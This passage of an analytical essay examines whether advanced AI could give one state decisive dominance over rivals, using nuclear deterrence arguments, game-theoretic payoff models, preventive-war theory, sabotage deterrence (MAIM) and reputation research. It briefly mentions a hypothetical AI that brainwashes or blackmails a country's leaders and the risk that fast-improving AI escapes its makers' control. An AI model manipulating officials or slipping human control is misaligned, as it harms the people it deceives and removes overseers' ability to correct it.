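**Missile defence.** Fearon thinks a near-perfect shield would be even harder to build than a disarming strike. Attackers can use hypersonic missiles, or weapons that travel partway round the Earth in orbit, and both can change course unpredictably. They can also add cheap decoys until the defender has too many objects to track. Even if a shield stopped every missile, a nuclear state could smuggle small bombs into the other country, as traffickers do with drugs.

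**Cyberattack.** Rodriguez, who interviewed Winter-Levy and Lalwani, lists cyberattack as perhaps the most plausible way to prevent retaliation, but the attacker could not test its malware on the real target. Fearon proposes disconnecting nuclear systems from outside networks far more rigorously and protecting the remaining radio links with strong encryption and printed tables of random codes. An attack would probably cut communications only temporarily, so the attacker would also have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government before the links came back.

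Fearon concedes that he has no answer to an AI that could brainwash or blackmail a country's leaders and officers, though he regards such an AI as fanciful.

### Could AI outrun the repairs?

Supporters of the dominance argument reply that Fearon's countermeasures take time. The essay *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* argues that military technology has always advanced slowly enough for rivals to protect their ability to retaliate. A state that automated its military research might jump years or decades ahead before its rival could adjust. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) gives the example of the Columbia-class missile submarine. The United States began building the first one in 2020, plans to finish it in 2031, and expects to use the class until late in the century. If AI made these submarines trackable in the 2030s, the country could not quickly replace them.

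But a government can disperse bombers, add decoys or disconnect a network much sooner than it can build a submarine. The attacker would also have to build vast numbers of sensors to search the oceans, and place some of them in waters that its rival patrols. A missile shield would require interceptors, factories and trained crews. Fast research therefore favours the attacker only if the attacker can also build quickly and its rival can't. A cyberattack needs the least construction, which makes it the most worrying of the three methods if AI progress is sudden.

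The Cold War offers some evidence about short periods of vulnerability. From the 1960s to the 1980s, the US Navy was good at tracking Soviet submarines because they were noisy and had to pass through narrow waters to reach the open Atlantic. The Soviet Union also had other nuclear forces, and the United States never attacked. Nor did the United States use its earlier nuclear monopoly to conquer the world. *Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won't end nuclear deterrence*, a summary of their interview, attributes this to ethical, political and normative constraints. It also accepts that very fast AI progress could open dangerous windows of vulnerability. A rival would be rash to rely on the leader's conscience during such a period.

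Another reply is that superintelligence might find methods nobody can foresee. Rendall and colleagues compare people who speculate about whether it could disarm a nuclear deterrent to gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them. Fearon doubts that we can define something we can't yet conceive of, and they object because they think he uses this doubt to discount the threat. Fearon answers that if AGI might do anything the laws of physics allow, the only sensible policy is to destroy all such work everywhere. He says racing to get it first would not help, because nobody could trust even their own government with such power. This is a good argument against racing, but it doesn't make an unforeseen weapon any less likely.

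Under Patell and Guest's test, a state has a decisive advantage only if it can reduce the expected harm from retaliation below a level it would find disastrous. A 95% effective attack on a rival with hundreds of warheads would fail that test. The nuclear objection is strong when the leader's rival is only months behind, since both would soon have similar tools for attack and defence, but it is weaker if the rival is a decade behind.

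### Theft and close followers

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that a leader is unlikely to get so far ahead. They picture AI progress as a series of capability levels, and find it more plausible that a decisive advantage depends on the size of the gap between rivals than on reaching a particular level. A state at level 30 might dominate one at level 15 but not one at level 29. Advocates of racing, in their account, assume that one level will give whoever reaches it a decisive advantage over everyone below, including a rival just one level behind.

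They doubt that a gap of that size would open. Returns to computing power and data may be diminishing, so the leader would need more of both for each further advance. A follower, meanwhile, can copy the leader's model by distillation or by stealing its weights, the numbers that define how the model works. They put AI companies' security at about level 2 or 3 on a five-level scale, where level 5 can withstand a top-priority operation by a well-resourced state, and they don't expect companies to reach level 4 or 5 quickly. A rival that feared permanent subjection might also turn to sabotage.

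They accept that AI could find better algorithms, which could help it find still better ones and give one state a large lead despite diminishing returns. But the faster AI improves, the more likely its makers are to lose control of it, and then no state has a decisive advantage. This answer is less reassuring than the others because it makes permanent dominance less likely by making a catastrophe more likely.

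Their conclusion about racing is also weaker than it first appears. They put it in a table of payoffs like the one for the basic game:

| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 3, 3 | 0, 3 |
| **A races** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum first give a state that races alone a payoff of 4. After considering doubts about a decisive advantage, they lower it to 3, the same as for mutual restraint, and say racing is therefore no longer the dominant strategy. But in this table, racing still does as well as restraint if the rival holds back, and better if the rival races. The case for restraint needs something more, such as a risk of accident that makes racing alone worth less than 3. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also rely on the claim that a state that holds back makes its rival less likely to race.

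Theft is also a limited way to catch up. A stolen model gives the thief the leader's capability on the day of the theft, but running millions of copies to do research takes chips, and the United States has far more of them. If research is automated, a rival with the same model and a sixth of the computing power may fall behind again.

### How large and how lasting the lead is

Measurements from the second half of 2026 put the best public Chinese models months behind the best American ones. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), published in July, found that this Chinese model, released in June, was about as capable overall as OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released six months earlier. On cyber tasks it matched Anthropic's Opus 4.6, which was four months older than GLM-5.2.

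A week after that assessment, Moonshot released Kimi K3. It beat leading American models in a test of front-end coding, as reported in Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). The American and British governments' testing centres then tried it on cyberattacks and found a much larger gap. UK AISI and CAISI's *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) includes these results:

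| Test | Kimi K3 | Leading US models |
|---|---|---|
| Average step reached in a simulated 32-step attack on a company network | 17 | 28.5 |
| Tasks in which the model gained the power to run any code on the target, out of 41 | 0 | 20 |

This is the skill that matters most for disarming a rival by cyberattack, although the simulated network had no active defenders and was nothing like a nuclear command system. The gap therefore looks negligible or large depending on the task. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the overall performance difference at about 3% in October, the lowest on record.

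The lead has also stayed between four and 14 months since 2023, according to Epoch AI. If small leads in AI naturally compounded, this one should have widened by now, unless compounding starts only when AI can do most of the research itself. The gap may also be larger than measured because of unreleased models.

In a November report, the House Committee on Homeland Security (2026) found that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models. If so, American companies could widen the gap by stopping distillation or keeping their best models to themselves. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that chip controls and a crackdown on distillation could leave Chinese models up to nine months behind, a gap within the range seen since 2023.

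China also has many developers following the American leaders. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) contrasts three American champions with a changing group of dozens of strong Chinese developers. An American lead over one of them would not be secure if another could take its place.

### How soon AI might automate its own research

Bostrom's comparison also depends on when advanced AI arrives and how quickly it takes effect. The 2023 survey's forecast was a 50% chance of AI outperforming people at nearly all tasks by 2047. Rendall and colleagues wrote in October 2026 that estimates had fallen quickly in recent years and many people now expected AGI within a decade. In the 2025 collection by Kreps and colleagues, Miles Brundage forecast that AI would be able to do most economically valuable computer work by 2027. Karl Mueller, a defence analyst in the same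 collection, did not expect AGI before the 2030s and thought economies and militaries would then need more than a few years to absorb it.

AI research is already partly automated. Rendall and colleagues suggest that the crucial role of coding agents in AI engineering may be an early stage of an intelligence explosion, the rapid cycle in which AI builds better AI. This makes it less likely that automation will happen all at once. If it happens gradually, a follower several months behind can start automating its own research before the leader has finished.

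How long the period of fastest AI progress lasts matters more to the rivalry than when AGI arrives. If it lasts five years, a state seven months behind the leader would go through nearly all of it at the same time as the leader. If it lasts three months, the leader may finish before the follower begins. The forecasts of when AGI will arrive do not settle which is more likely, and governments would probably find out only once this period had begun.

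### Three ways the race could turn out

| Outcome | What the leader gains | What the rival can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent dominance | It can impose its will indefinitely | Nothing that changes the leader's payoff |
| A temporary lead | It does better until the rival catches up, and may keep some of the gains | Punish later |
| Continued rivalry on new terms | Wealth and better weapons, but no safety from retaliation | Punish at any time, perhaps in new ways |

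Only permanent dominance would completely remove the rival's power to punish. A temporary lead delays punishment, much as slow detection does. With the payoffs in the shared table and a discount factor of 0.9 per year, a state would still be deterred from cheating if its lead protected it from punishment for six years, but not for seven. This assumes that the rival could eventually punish it as severely as before, but a state that used its lead to seize territory might keep that territory after the lead ended. Fearon's example is a Chinese attack on Taiwan in which AGI helps to disable American forces early on.

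If the rivalry continues, new weapons might even give the loser more ways to retaliate. Fearon expects AGI to give countries more means of harming each other's populations from a distance.

Even if the loser of the race can still deter an invasion, as Fearon argues, it may no longer be able to enforce an agreement on AI. Nobody would believe a threat of nuclear war over an oversized training run. To punish that kind of cheating, a state needs smaller penalties, such as tariffs, export bans or a return to racing. Patell and Guest suggest that a state with enough AI-driven growth might care less about how other states treat it. Safety restraint therefore depends partly on whether the leader would still need its rival's trade, minerals or cooperation after the race.

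A government can think permanent dominance unlikely and still be tempted to race for it. Suppose a state that breaks an agreement might gain permanent dominance, which gives it 5 in every round, and otherwise faces a race for ever. With a discount factor of 0.9, steady restraint is worth 30, while cheating is worth 50 if it succeeds and 14 if it fails. Cheating is better only if the state thinks its chance of success is above 44%. If dominance were worth 20 a round from the second round on, a chance of just over 9% would be enough.

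### What officials expect

American officials often talk about winning. In 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. The Trump administration's 2025 AI Action Plan has "Winning the Race" in its title. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite both as signs of support for racing, and add that Aschenbrenner's essay has reportedly influenced policy circles in Washington. But officials seldom explain what would happen to the loser. Even Trump's wish to keep the American lead implies that the lead must be defended year after year, which is hard to reconcile with a race that ends.

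The House committee's November report describes a long contest over markets. Its chairmen compare Chinese AI models to equipment from Huawei and ZTE, which spread through American networks because it was cheap and worked, but was then expensive to remove. The report treats China's release of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, as a deliberate strategy to make other countries dependent on Chinese AI. It recommends building an American alternative and working with allies, both of which are measures suited to a continuing rivalry.

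The evidence about Chinese expectations is thinner. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite a 2025 review by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, which found no support in public rhetoric or investment for the view that China was racing to AGI. The open-weight releases also suggest that it was not, since a government that expected a few months' lead to decide the future would have good reason to stop its companies from giving their models away. But the releases could also be a sensible tactic for a country that is behind, so they do not rule out a race to AGI later.

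Officials on both sides could change their minds about superintelligence quickly. Rendall and colleagues think policymakers are likely to dismiss it as science fiction while they lack concrete evidence of it. But if a rival's leading systems were visibly improving themselves, Rendall and colleagues think a government might risk nuclear war rather than let that rival gain a decisive advantage.

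## When a longer future makes restraint harder

The threat behind grim trigger works best on patient governments, because they care most about the later rewards they would lose by cheating. But if beating a rival today would improve a government's position in every later round, valuing the future more also gives it more reason to fight, arm or race.

### Conflict as an investment

The economists Skaperdas and Syropoulos asked in 1996 whether the shadow of the future can harm cooperation. In their model, rivals in conflict cannot settle, and they spend more on arms when they give the future more weight. Garfinkel and Skaperdas added the option to settle in a model published in 2000. They found that even fully informed rivals may choose war, and are more likely to do so the more they value the future.

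*Conflict, settlement, and the shadow of the future* (McBride and Skaperdas, 2014) gives a simple version. Two equally strong sides contest a prize worth 100 in each round. Each spends 30 a round on arms because neither can rely on a promise to disarm. If they split the prize, each is left with 20 a round. If either side fights, each has an even chance of winning, and the fighting destroys 30 of that round's prize. The loser drops out for good, and the winner gets the whole prize in every later round and no longer needs arms.

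In the first round, fighting is worth 5 on average, while settling is worth 20. In each later round, an even chance of holding the whole prize is worth 50 on average, while settling is still worth 20.

| Discount factor | Total from settling | Total from fighting |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 25 | 17.5 |
| 0.33 | 30 | 30 |
| 0.9 | 200 | 455 |

An impatient side settles and a patient one fights, although both know exactly how strong the other is and neither is in decline.

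The threshold of one third comes from comparing the 30 that a fight destroys once with the 60 that the two sides together spend on arms in every later round of an armed peace. Fighting is the better choice when the discount factor is above 30/(30 + 60). If the two sides could agree to cut their arms spending to 5 each, the threshold would rise to 0.75, and if they could disarm completely, fighting would never be the better choice. Patience leads to war here only because the alternative is an expensive armed peace. Patient states that could enforce mutual restraint would prefer it to fighting.

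McBride and Skaperdas doubt that the threat of later punishment could enforce disarmament in this setting, since a side that has lost everything cannot punish anyone. The same doubt applies to AI if the winner of a race gains a decisive strategic advantage. The equivalent of arms spending would be the yearly burden of keeping up with a rival, including the accidents that racing makes more likely. A government that expects to bear this burden for decades may prefer one dangerous sprint.

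### When power is about to shift

A state can also have reason to fight because its rival is getting stronger. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell 2006) explains when the two can still reach a bargain.

Suppose States A and B divide a benefit worth 100 each round. A would have a 30% chance of winning a war fought now, but a 70% chance from the next round on. War permanently destroys a fifth of the benefit, and the winner keeps the remaining 80 each round. If B fights now, it has a 70% chance of getting 80 a round, which is worth 56 a round.

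To prevent this war, A can offer B the whole 100 in the first round. But once A is stronger, it can get 56 a round by fighting, so it will not accept less. From then on, B can count on at most 44 a round.

| Discount factor | B's total from fighting now | The most A can credibly offer B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 112 | 144 |
| 0.9 | 560 | 496 |

With a discount factor of 0.9, B attacks. Both states would be better off if A could promise B a larger share later, but A would have no reason to keep that promise. The same kind of commitment problem undermines Tan's suggestion of sharing the gains from AGI after the race.

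The speed of the shift matters as much as its size. If A's chance of winning rose by 10 percentage points a round over four rounds, A could credibly offer B up to 633 at the higher discount factor, which is more than B could get by fighting. Powell shows that, in general, bargaining fails when the shift in power from one round to the next is larger than what the two states would save by not fighting. An AI lead that grew over ten years would therefore leave much more room for a deal than one that grew in a few months.

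Powell finds the same mechanism in surprise attacks and in disputes over territory that is a source of military power, such as the Golan Heights in 1967. A state that waits gives its rival the chance to strike first, and a state that gives up high ground will be weaker in the next dispute. Advanced AI chips resemble such territory, because a country that sells them to a rival may face a stronger rival the next time they bargain.

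The mechanism can also operate inside a state. A ruling faction may fight if it is more likely to keep power after a victory than after a settlement, even though the country as a whole would gain by settling. Models that treat each state as a single player leave this out.

Powell also describes a second route to war, which needs no shift in power and is closer to McBride and Skaperdas's example. A state may be able to deter its rival indefinitely, but the cost of doing so can make war seem cheaper. In 1953, President Eisenhower wrote to his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, that the cost of deterring the Soviet Union indefinitely might "drive us to war" or lead to some form of dictatorship. He thought the United States might then have to consider starting a war at the best moment, out of duty to future generations. The United States never started that war, but his letter shows that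 concern for the distant future can be an argument for attack.

### Two laboratory tests

*The Dark Side of the Future* (Tingley 2011) tested James Fearon's model of preventive war. Player A proposed how to divide one dollar, and Player B accepted or rejected the offer. After a rejection, each player paid 20 cents and a lottery gave one of them the full dollar in that round and every later one. A's chance of winning the lottery rose from 30% in the first round to 70% afterwards, so B's chance fell from 70% to 30%.

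The game had a 30% chance of continuing after each round in one group of 36 students and a 70% chance in another group of 36. Each student played the full set of opponents twice. In theory, B should accept an offer of 73 cents in the first group but reject any offer in the second, even the whole dollar. The table shows how often B rejected the first offer.

| First offers | 30% chance of continuing | 70% chance of continuing |
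|---|---|---|
| All offers, first time through | 55% | 54% |
| All offers, second time through | 51% | 63% |
| Offers of at least 70 cents, second time through | 35% | 61% |

The difference across all offers is weak evidence, since it appeared only with experience and was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.08). The difference is much clearer among generous offers. In the group with the short future, Player A offered only 63 cents on average even in the second set of games, so many rejections there were probably more a response to a poor offer than to fear of decline. The students' behaviour moved closer to the theory as they learned the game, but it remained far from the predicted extremes, in which either no offers or all offers are rejected.

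McBride and Skaperdas found a larger effect when they had 72 students at the University of California, Los Angeles, play their own game for cash. Each student chose "split" or "flip", and the instructions avoided words like "war". The researchers varied only the chance of another round.

| Chance of another round | Students who chose to fight | Pairs that settled |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 27% | 51% |
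| 0.5 | 63% | 13% |
| 0.75 | 66% | 8% |

Settlement was so rare because either player could start a fight alone. In Dal Bó's prisoner's dilemma, which used the same three probabilities of another round, people cooperated more as the probability rose. Whether a longer future made people more or less cooperative therefore depended on whether an attack removed the opponent.

The choice between splitting and flipping was simpler than the choices governments face. Each student made one choice per match, and a decision to split applied to every later round, so nobody could build trust, punish a betrayal or change course. The result is good evidence that people notice the value of a permanent advantage, but much weaker evidence about what they would do if the loser could still retaliate, which is the main uncertainty about AI.

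### Holding out for a better deal

A long future can also obstruct an agreement when neither side can eliminate the other. The usual repeated game has one cooperative outcome, which the players either stick to or abandon. In *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, Fearon (1998) points out that states first have to choose among many possible agreements, some better for one side and some for the other.

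In his model, two states can choose between two deals, and each prefers a different one. Until one state gives way, both are worse off for having no agreement. Once they have a deal, they enforce it with grim trigger. Patience makes enforcement easier, but it also leads each state to hold out longer for the deal it prefers, because that deal is worth more when the state will enjoy it for longer, and waiting is less painful.

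In Fearon's example, a state's gain over having no deal is 20% larger under the better agreement than under the worse one. The first row below is his, and the other rows apply his formula to more patient governments.

| Yearly discount rate | Average delay before a deal | Chance of a deal within a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 year | 63% |
| 5% | 2 years | 39% |
| 2% | 5 years | 18% |

These delays come from the model's slowest equilibrium. In other equilibria, one side may concede at once. Fearon also admits that if states can make compromise offers at any time, it is theoretically unclear whether patience causes delay. His result shows that long horizons can produce a stalemate, but not how often they do.

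Fearon thinks the early Cold War arms race fits this pattern. Both superpowers expected to deal with each other for a long time, which should have made arms control easier, yet they kept building. In 1955, Dulles argued that the Soviet economy could not match American military output indefinitely and that the United States should not give up this bargaining power without getting much in return. He knew the race was expensive but expected the Soviets to concede first. Fearon accepts that the difficulty of inspecting Soviet weapons also mattered, and that researchers have no good way to measure how much leaders discount the future.

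The two countries' positions in AI would encourage the same kind of hard bargaining. An agreement to freeze present capabilities would preserve the American lead, while a common ceiling would let China catch up. If both governments expected the agreement to last for decades, each would have good reason to hold out for better terms. In Fearon's model, states settle sooner when the benefits of cooperation are short-lived. A one-year slowdown might therefore be easier to agree on than a permanent one, although each renewal would reopen the argument over terms.

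Delay could be especially harmful with AI, because the states would keep racing while they negotiated. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, pacing works only if it starts before capability is too far ahead of safety. But Fearon's formula implies that governments settle faster when going without a deal harms them more, so a shared fear of accidents should shorten the delay.

In a footnote on civil wars, Fearon warns that the threat of tit-for-tat retaliation may not protect a power-sharing deal, because a faction that gains control of the state can use one betrayal to destroy its opponents or weaken them permanently. This makes control of the state very hard to share. A technology that gave its owner a decisive advantage would be hard to share for the same reason.

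### A shorter future or a bigger prize

Expecting one state to become dominant shortens the shadow of the future if its dominance would leave fewer rounds in which anyone can punish cheating. This is the only effect if a government's present conduct doesn't influence who becomes dominant. Patience then still helps sustain restraint in the remaining rounds.

A longer future can make restraint harder when racing now improves a government's chance of being the dominant state later. That prize also lies in the future, so a more patient government values it more. The RAND model of a many-round race by Abraham and colleagues can represent both this effect and the way future dealings support restraint. The table uses the earlier example with the smaller prize to show how greater patience changes the highest arrival chance at which restraint can survive.

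| How long the effects of AGI last | Limit at δ = 0.9 | Limit at δ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| Advantage fixed at 100, harm fixed at 10 | 44% | 49% |
| Advantage of 10 a round for ever, harm fixed at 10 | 44% | 11% |
| Advantage of 10 a round and harm of 1 a round, both for ever | 44% | 49% |

When the advantage from winning is a fixed sum, patience makes restraint slightly easier. When the advantage is a benefit that never ends, greater patience raises its present value from 100 to 1,000, and the limit falls sharply. If the harm lasts just as long, it grows in the same proportion and restraint becomes easier again. A government that counts the long-term benefits of winning but treats an accident as a temporary setback will therefore wrongly conclude that its patience is a reason to abandon restraint.

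In another RAND paper, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) is more pessimistic about repetition than Abraham and colleagues. Root models the United States and China as players who would achieve the most economic growth by cooperating, but who sabotage each other when they play only once. Root then adds repeated play, "wonder weapons" that might follow an AGI breakthrough, and the possibility of a preemptive strike, each of which makes competition worse.

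The two RAND papers can both be right, because the effect of repetition depends on what states carry from one round to the next. Repetition supports restraint if they mainly carry forward the ability to reward and punish, but undermines it if they mainly carry forward an advantage over each other. Root's last version of the model adds risks that build up over time and threaten both countries, such as misuse, the spread of dangerous systems, and AI that does not do what its makers intend. These risks could create conditions for cooperation, much as lasting harm does in the table.

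### Threatening sabotage

If a state could escape punishment by winning, its rivals might try to punish it before it wins. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang have proposed a form of deterrence that would work this way. They call it mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of nuclear deterrence. Rivals would respond to any state's aggressive bid for AI dominance with preventive sabotage, as described in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025).

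TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI* gives cyberattacks on data centres as an example of such sabotage. The United States might threaten such attacks to stop China from reaching superintelligence, and China or Russia could be expected to make the same threat to stop the United States. A state that expected sabotage might never try to reach superintelligence.

IAPS distinguishes a prediction from a recommendation that people often confuse with it. The prediction is that China would act to avoid losing its power to an American superintelligence, and that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war. The recommendation is that the two countries should develop AI slowly and safely together, with the threat of sabotage still in place. Someone can accept the prediction and reject the recommendation, because a standoff can exist without being the safest option.

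Suppose mutual restraint is worth 3 a round, as in the shared table. An all-out sprint yields nothing in its first round, then has a 20% chance of bringing dominance worth 20 a round and otherwise leads to a permanent race worth 1 a round. After the first round, the sprint is worth 4.8 a round on average, so a government with a discount factor above 0.625 would choose it over restraint. If the threatened sabotage could stop six in ten of the sprints that would otherwise succeed, the chance of dominance would drop to 8% and the average to about 2.5, which is less than restraint is worth, so even a very patient government would not sprint.

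The threat is believable for the same reason that State B attacks in Powell's model. A government that expects to be much weaker soon has a strong motive to act while it can, and the more it values the future, the stronger the motive. But Powell's model is a theory of why wars start, and the same motive could also lead a government to carry out the threat, particularly if its rival had stopped sprinting but could not prove it.

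Michael Mazarr, one of the three RAND researchers who assessed the proposal, argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that neither country could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. He doubts that intelligence about a rival's progress would be reliable enough to justify starting a war, and he sees no obvious threshold at which to attack. A state that reached superintelligence before anyone attacked it could then block the attack, so the threat may fail against the fastest sprint, the one that matters most. He also thinks the policy would be deeply destabilising.

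The first objection is the most open to dispute. Sabotage might need to hit only the few sites doing the most advanced work, and a cyberattack could reach them without missiles. But a government that feared such an attack could spread its work over more sites and hide it better. That would make it harder for rivals to sabotage the work, and also to check whether the government was keeping to an agreed pace. The lack of a clear threshold for attack is a more serious problem. Deterrence requires each side to know what would provoke an attack, but AI capability rises gradually, through work that looks similar whether or not its aim is dominance.

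Mazarr's alternative combines mutual restraint with resilience. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) develop the idea of resilience for the United States. They would make its AI ecosystem harder to disrupt and build defences against an adversary's rapidly changing AI-enabled forces. Their strategy aims to avoid disaster and keep options open whatever course AI takes, rather than to win the race or slow it down.

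Resilience discourages a sprint by making victory less valuable. If defences cut the value of dominance in the example from 20 a round to 10, the average payoff from sprinting after the first round would be 2.8, and restraint would be better at any discount factor. Resilience doesn't require a state to attack a rival or judge when that rival has gone too far. It also leaves the weaker state able to punish cheating later. But resilience alone doesn't slow dangerous development, so the risk of accidents would remain unless the two governments also agreed on restraint.

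## Reputation between rival states

In the models so far, the injured rival carries out any punishment, but reputation can lead other states to respond too. Downs and Jones (2002), in *Reputation, Compliance, and International Law*, treat a state's reputation as what others currently believe about how reliably it keeps its commitments. When a state breaks a promise, the victim may retaliate. Any government that learns of the breach may also trust the state less and offer it less in later agreements, even if the breach did not harm that government.

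Publicising violations to the whole world helps if states keep their word to protect their reputations, but adds little if they keep it because they fear retaliation.

Reputation also depends on others being unsure what a state wants. If they already knew, they would learn nothing from its past conduct. Game theorists call a player's hidden characteristics its type. One type of state might hold back for as long as its rival does, while another might be waiting for a good moment to race.

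### How a small doubt can sustain restraint

Backward induction implies that two rational states will race from the start if both know which round is the last. Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues (1982), in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, avoid this conclusion by supposing that one player is slightly unsure whether the other is simply maximizing its payoff. For example, State B might think there is a 10% chance that State A will follow tit-for-tat whatever happens, and a 90% chance that A is an ordinary state that wants the highest total payoff.

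B can restrain itself until A races, and race from then on. If A is committed to tit-for-tat, B gets 3 points a round with the payoffs in the shared table, instead of the 1 it would get from mutual racing. If A is an ordinary state, B loses at most 1 point, in the round when A surprises it. With 60 rounds left, the possible gain is 120 points. If there is a 10% chance that A is committed, the expected gain is 12 points, which outweighs the risk of losing 1.

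If an ordinary A raced while B held back, it would reveal that it was not committed, because a committed state would never do that. Both would then race until the end, and A would have gained at most 4 points over a permanent race. While many rounds remain, A does better by behaving exactly as a committed state would. B therefore learns nothing from A's good conduct and remains unsure whether A is committed.

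A's reputation loses value as the end approaches, because fewer rounds remain in which A can benefit from it. In the last round it has no value, so an ordinary A races. B can foresee this and may race first. Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues calculate a limit on how early racing can begin, provided the states do not settle on an equilibrium when another would be better for both. With the shared payoffs, the limit is 6/q + 3 rounds before the end, where q is the chance that A is committed.

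| Chance that A is committed | Earliest that cheating can begin |
|---|---|
| 50% | 15 rounds before the end |
| 10% | 63 rounds before the end |
| 1% | 603 rounds before the end |

The limit is the same however long the game lasts. With a 10% chance that A is committed, a game of 1,000 rounds has at least 937 rounds of restraint, but the formula guarantees none in a game of 50. If a round is a month, 63 rounds are just over five years, so two governments that expected AGI on a known date within five years could not rely on this result. (Restraint might last longer than the formula implies. In one of the paper's examples, the formula allows cheating to begin ten rounds before the end, when it should occur only in the last round.)

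Restraint can survive on very little doubt. Even if B knows that A is an ordinary state, restraint can last as long as A is unsure whether B knows, because both gain by keeping up the pretence. A very small uncertainty about the number of rounds can have a similar effect, according to *Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*. Andreoni and Miller tested the 1982 model directly in the laboratory and found that it predicted behaviour well (*Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*).

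Another version of the model may fit AI better. In it, a government might fear an accident so much that it would rather hold back together with its rival than race alone, as in a stag hunt. If each side thinks the other might have this preference, there is an equilibrium in which both hold back until the last few rounds, though other outcomes are also possible. But if everyone knows that either government would always prefer to race alone, both race from the start. A leader who publicly insists on winning whatever the consequences therefore removes uncertainty that could have helped sustain restraint.

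### Do governments judge one another by the past?

Political scientists disagree about whether governments draw the conclusions these models require. Most of the dispute concerns a reputation for resolve, or willingness to risk war. States in an AI agreement would need that reputation to make their threats of punishment believable, but they would also need a reputation for keeping promises.

Mercer, in *Reputation and international politics*, examined a series of crises before the First World War and concluded that a reputation is not worth fighting for. As his critics Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo (2015) summarise his argument in *Revisiting Reputation*, leaders attribute a rival's retreat to circumstances but its firmness to character, so an adversary can gain a reputation for toughness but not for weakness. Leaders still worry about looking weak. Appel (2013), in *America's Reputation Isn't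 On The Line*, quotes Mercer's example of Dean Acheson, the US secretary of state, who was certain in 1950 that American credibility was at stake in Korea.

If Mercer's psychological theory applies to rivalry over AI, a state's rivals will give it little credit for restraint. Beijing might attribute an American slowdown to an electricity shortage or pressure from voters, yet treat an American speedup as proof of what the United States really wants.

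Daryl Press reached a similar conclusion from different cases. *The Credibility of Power* examines German decisions during the crises of the 1930s, when Britain and France repeatedly gave way to Hitler. He found that German leaders did not judge British and French threats by those countries' record of keeping commitments. In his view, leaders in a crisis ask whether the other side has the power to carry out its threat and an interest in doing so. His book *Calculating Credibility* also covers the superpower confrontations over Berlin.

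Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo reply that leaders learn about a rival's interests partly from its past conduct. When a state gives way on an issue, others conclude that it doesn't care much about that issue. They may later act on this conclusion without mentioning the event behind it, so a historian who reads only what leaders said during a crisis could miss the influence of reputation. Before Argentina invaded the Falkland Islands in 1982, its foreign minister reasoned from British conduct over Suez and Rhodesia that Britain would not respond with force. Once the crisis began, Argentine representatives said only that Britain did not value the islands enough to fight. Britain's reputation influenced the decision to invade but was a poor guide to how Britain would respond, since it did fight.

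Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo tested their argument with data on 2,332 military incidents, from threats to wars, between 1816 and 2001. They counted a state as having a bad reputation if it had recently yielded in a dispute without using force.

| Comparison | Difference in later challenges |
|---|---|
| Yielded last year, against not having yielded in ten years | More than twice as likely |
| The same, leaving out the state it yielded to | About 60% more likely |
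| Yielded over territory last year (new territorial challenges only) | More than 15 times as likely |
| No military victory in ten years, against a victory last year | 50% more likely |

The second row is the best evidence for reputation as distinct from retaliation or repeated bullying, because these challengers had only watched the earlier dispute. The estimates control for military power, alliances, distance and how often the target had been in disputes. But a state may yield because it is becoming weaker in ways the data don't capture, and that weakness could also attract challengers. The researchers also compared each pair of countries with itself over time, but this removes only the lasting differences between pairs, so it would not rule out this explanation.

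These results suggest that a state has reason to respond to a breach of safety restraint, because ignoring it may invite more breaches. But a state that slows its AI development under pressure may also appear to have yielded, and so attract demands on other issues. A slowdown that both governments announce together should look less like yielding.

Government debt provides evidence about promises rather than threats. Tomz (2007) examined three centuries of lending to governments, using archives in nine countries and data on all sovereign borrowers. Investors consistently used a government's record to decide how to treat it, and governments repaid to protect their reputations. Tomz found little evidence that creditors had enforced repayment with military threats, trade sanctions or joint boycotts of defaulters.

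This is strong evidence that reputation can support promises that no court will enforce, but debts are unusually easy to monitor. Everyone can see a missed payment, and each investor can respond alone by refusing to lend or by charging higher interest. A breach of an AI agreement would be harder to detect, and the countries that noticed it might have no equally simple response.

A review of recent books, *Redefining the Debate Over Reputation and Credibility in International Security*, describes a step towards consensus that reputation matters, though more in some circumstances than others. For AI, the important question is therefore which parts of a state's record a rival would consider relevant.

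### A separate record for each kind of promise

Downs and Jones argue that most states have several reputations. The United States paid its NATO bills while it was behind on its United Nations dues, and officials at each organisation responded to its payment record with their own organisation. Similarly, the United States and its European allies worked together against Slobodan Milošević's Yugoslavia while quarrelling over banana imports.

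The burden of keeping a promise changes over time and differs between agreements. A recession might make it hard for a government to keep its tariffs low but not affect its ability to observe an arms treaty. Downs and Jones therefore argue that a breach should lower expectations only about agreements that are exposed to similar changes in burden and that the violator values no more than the one it broke.

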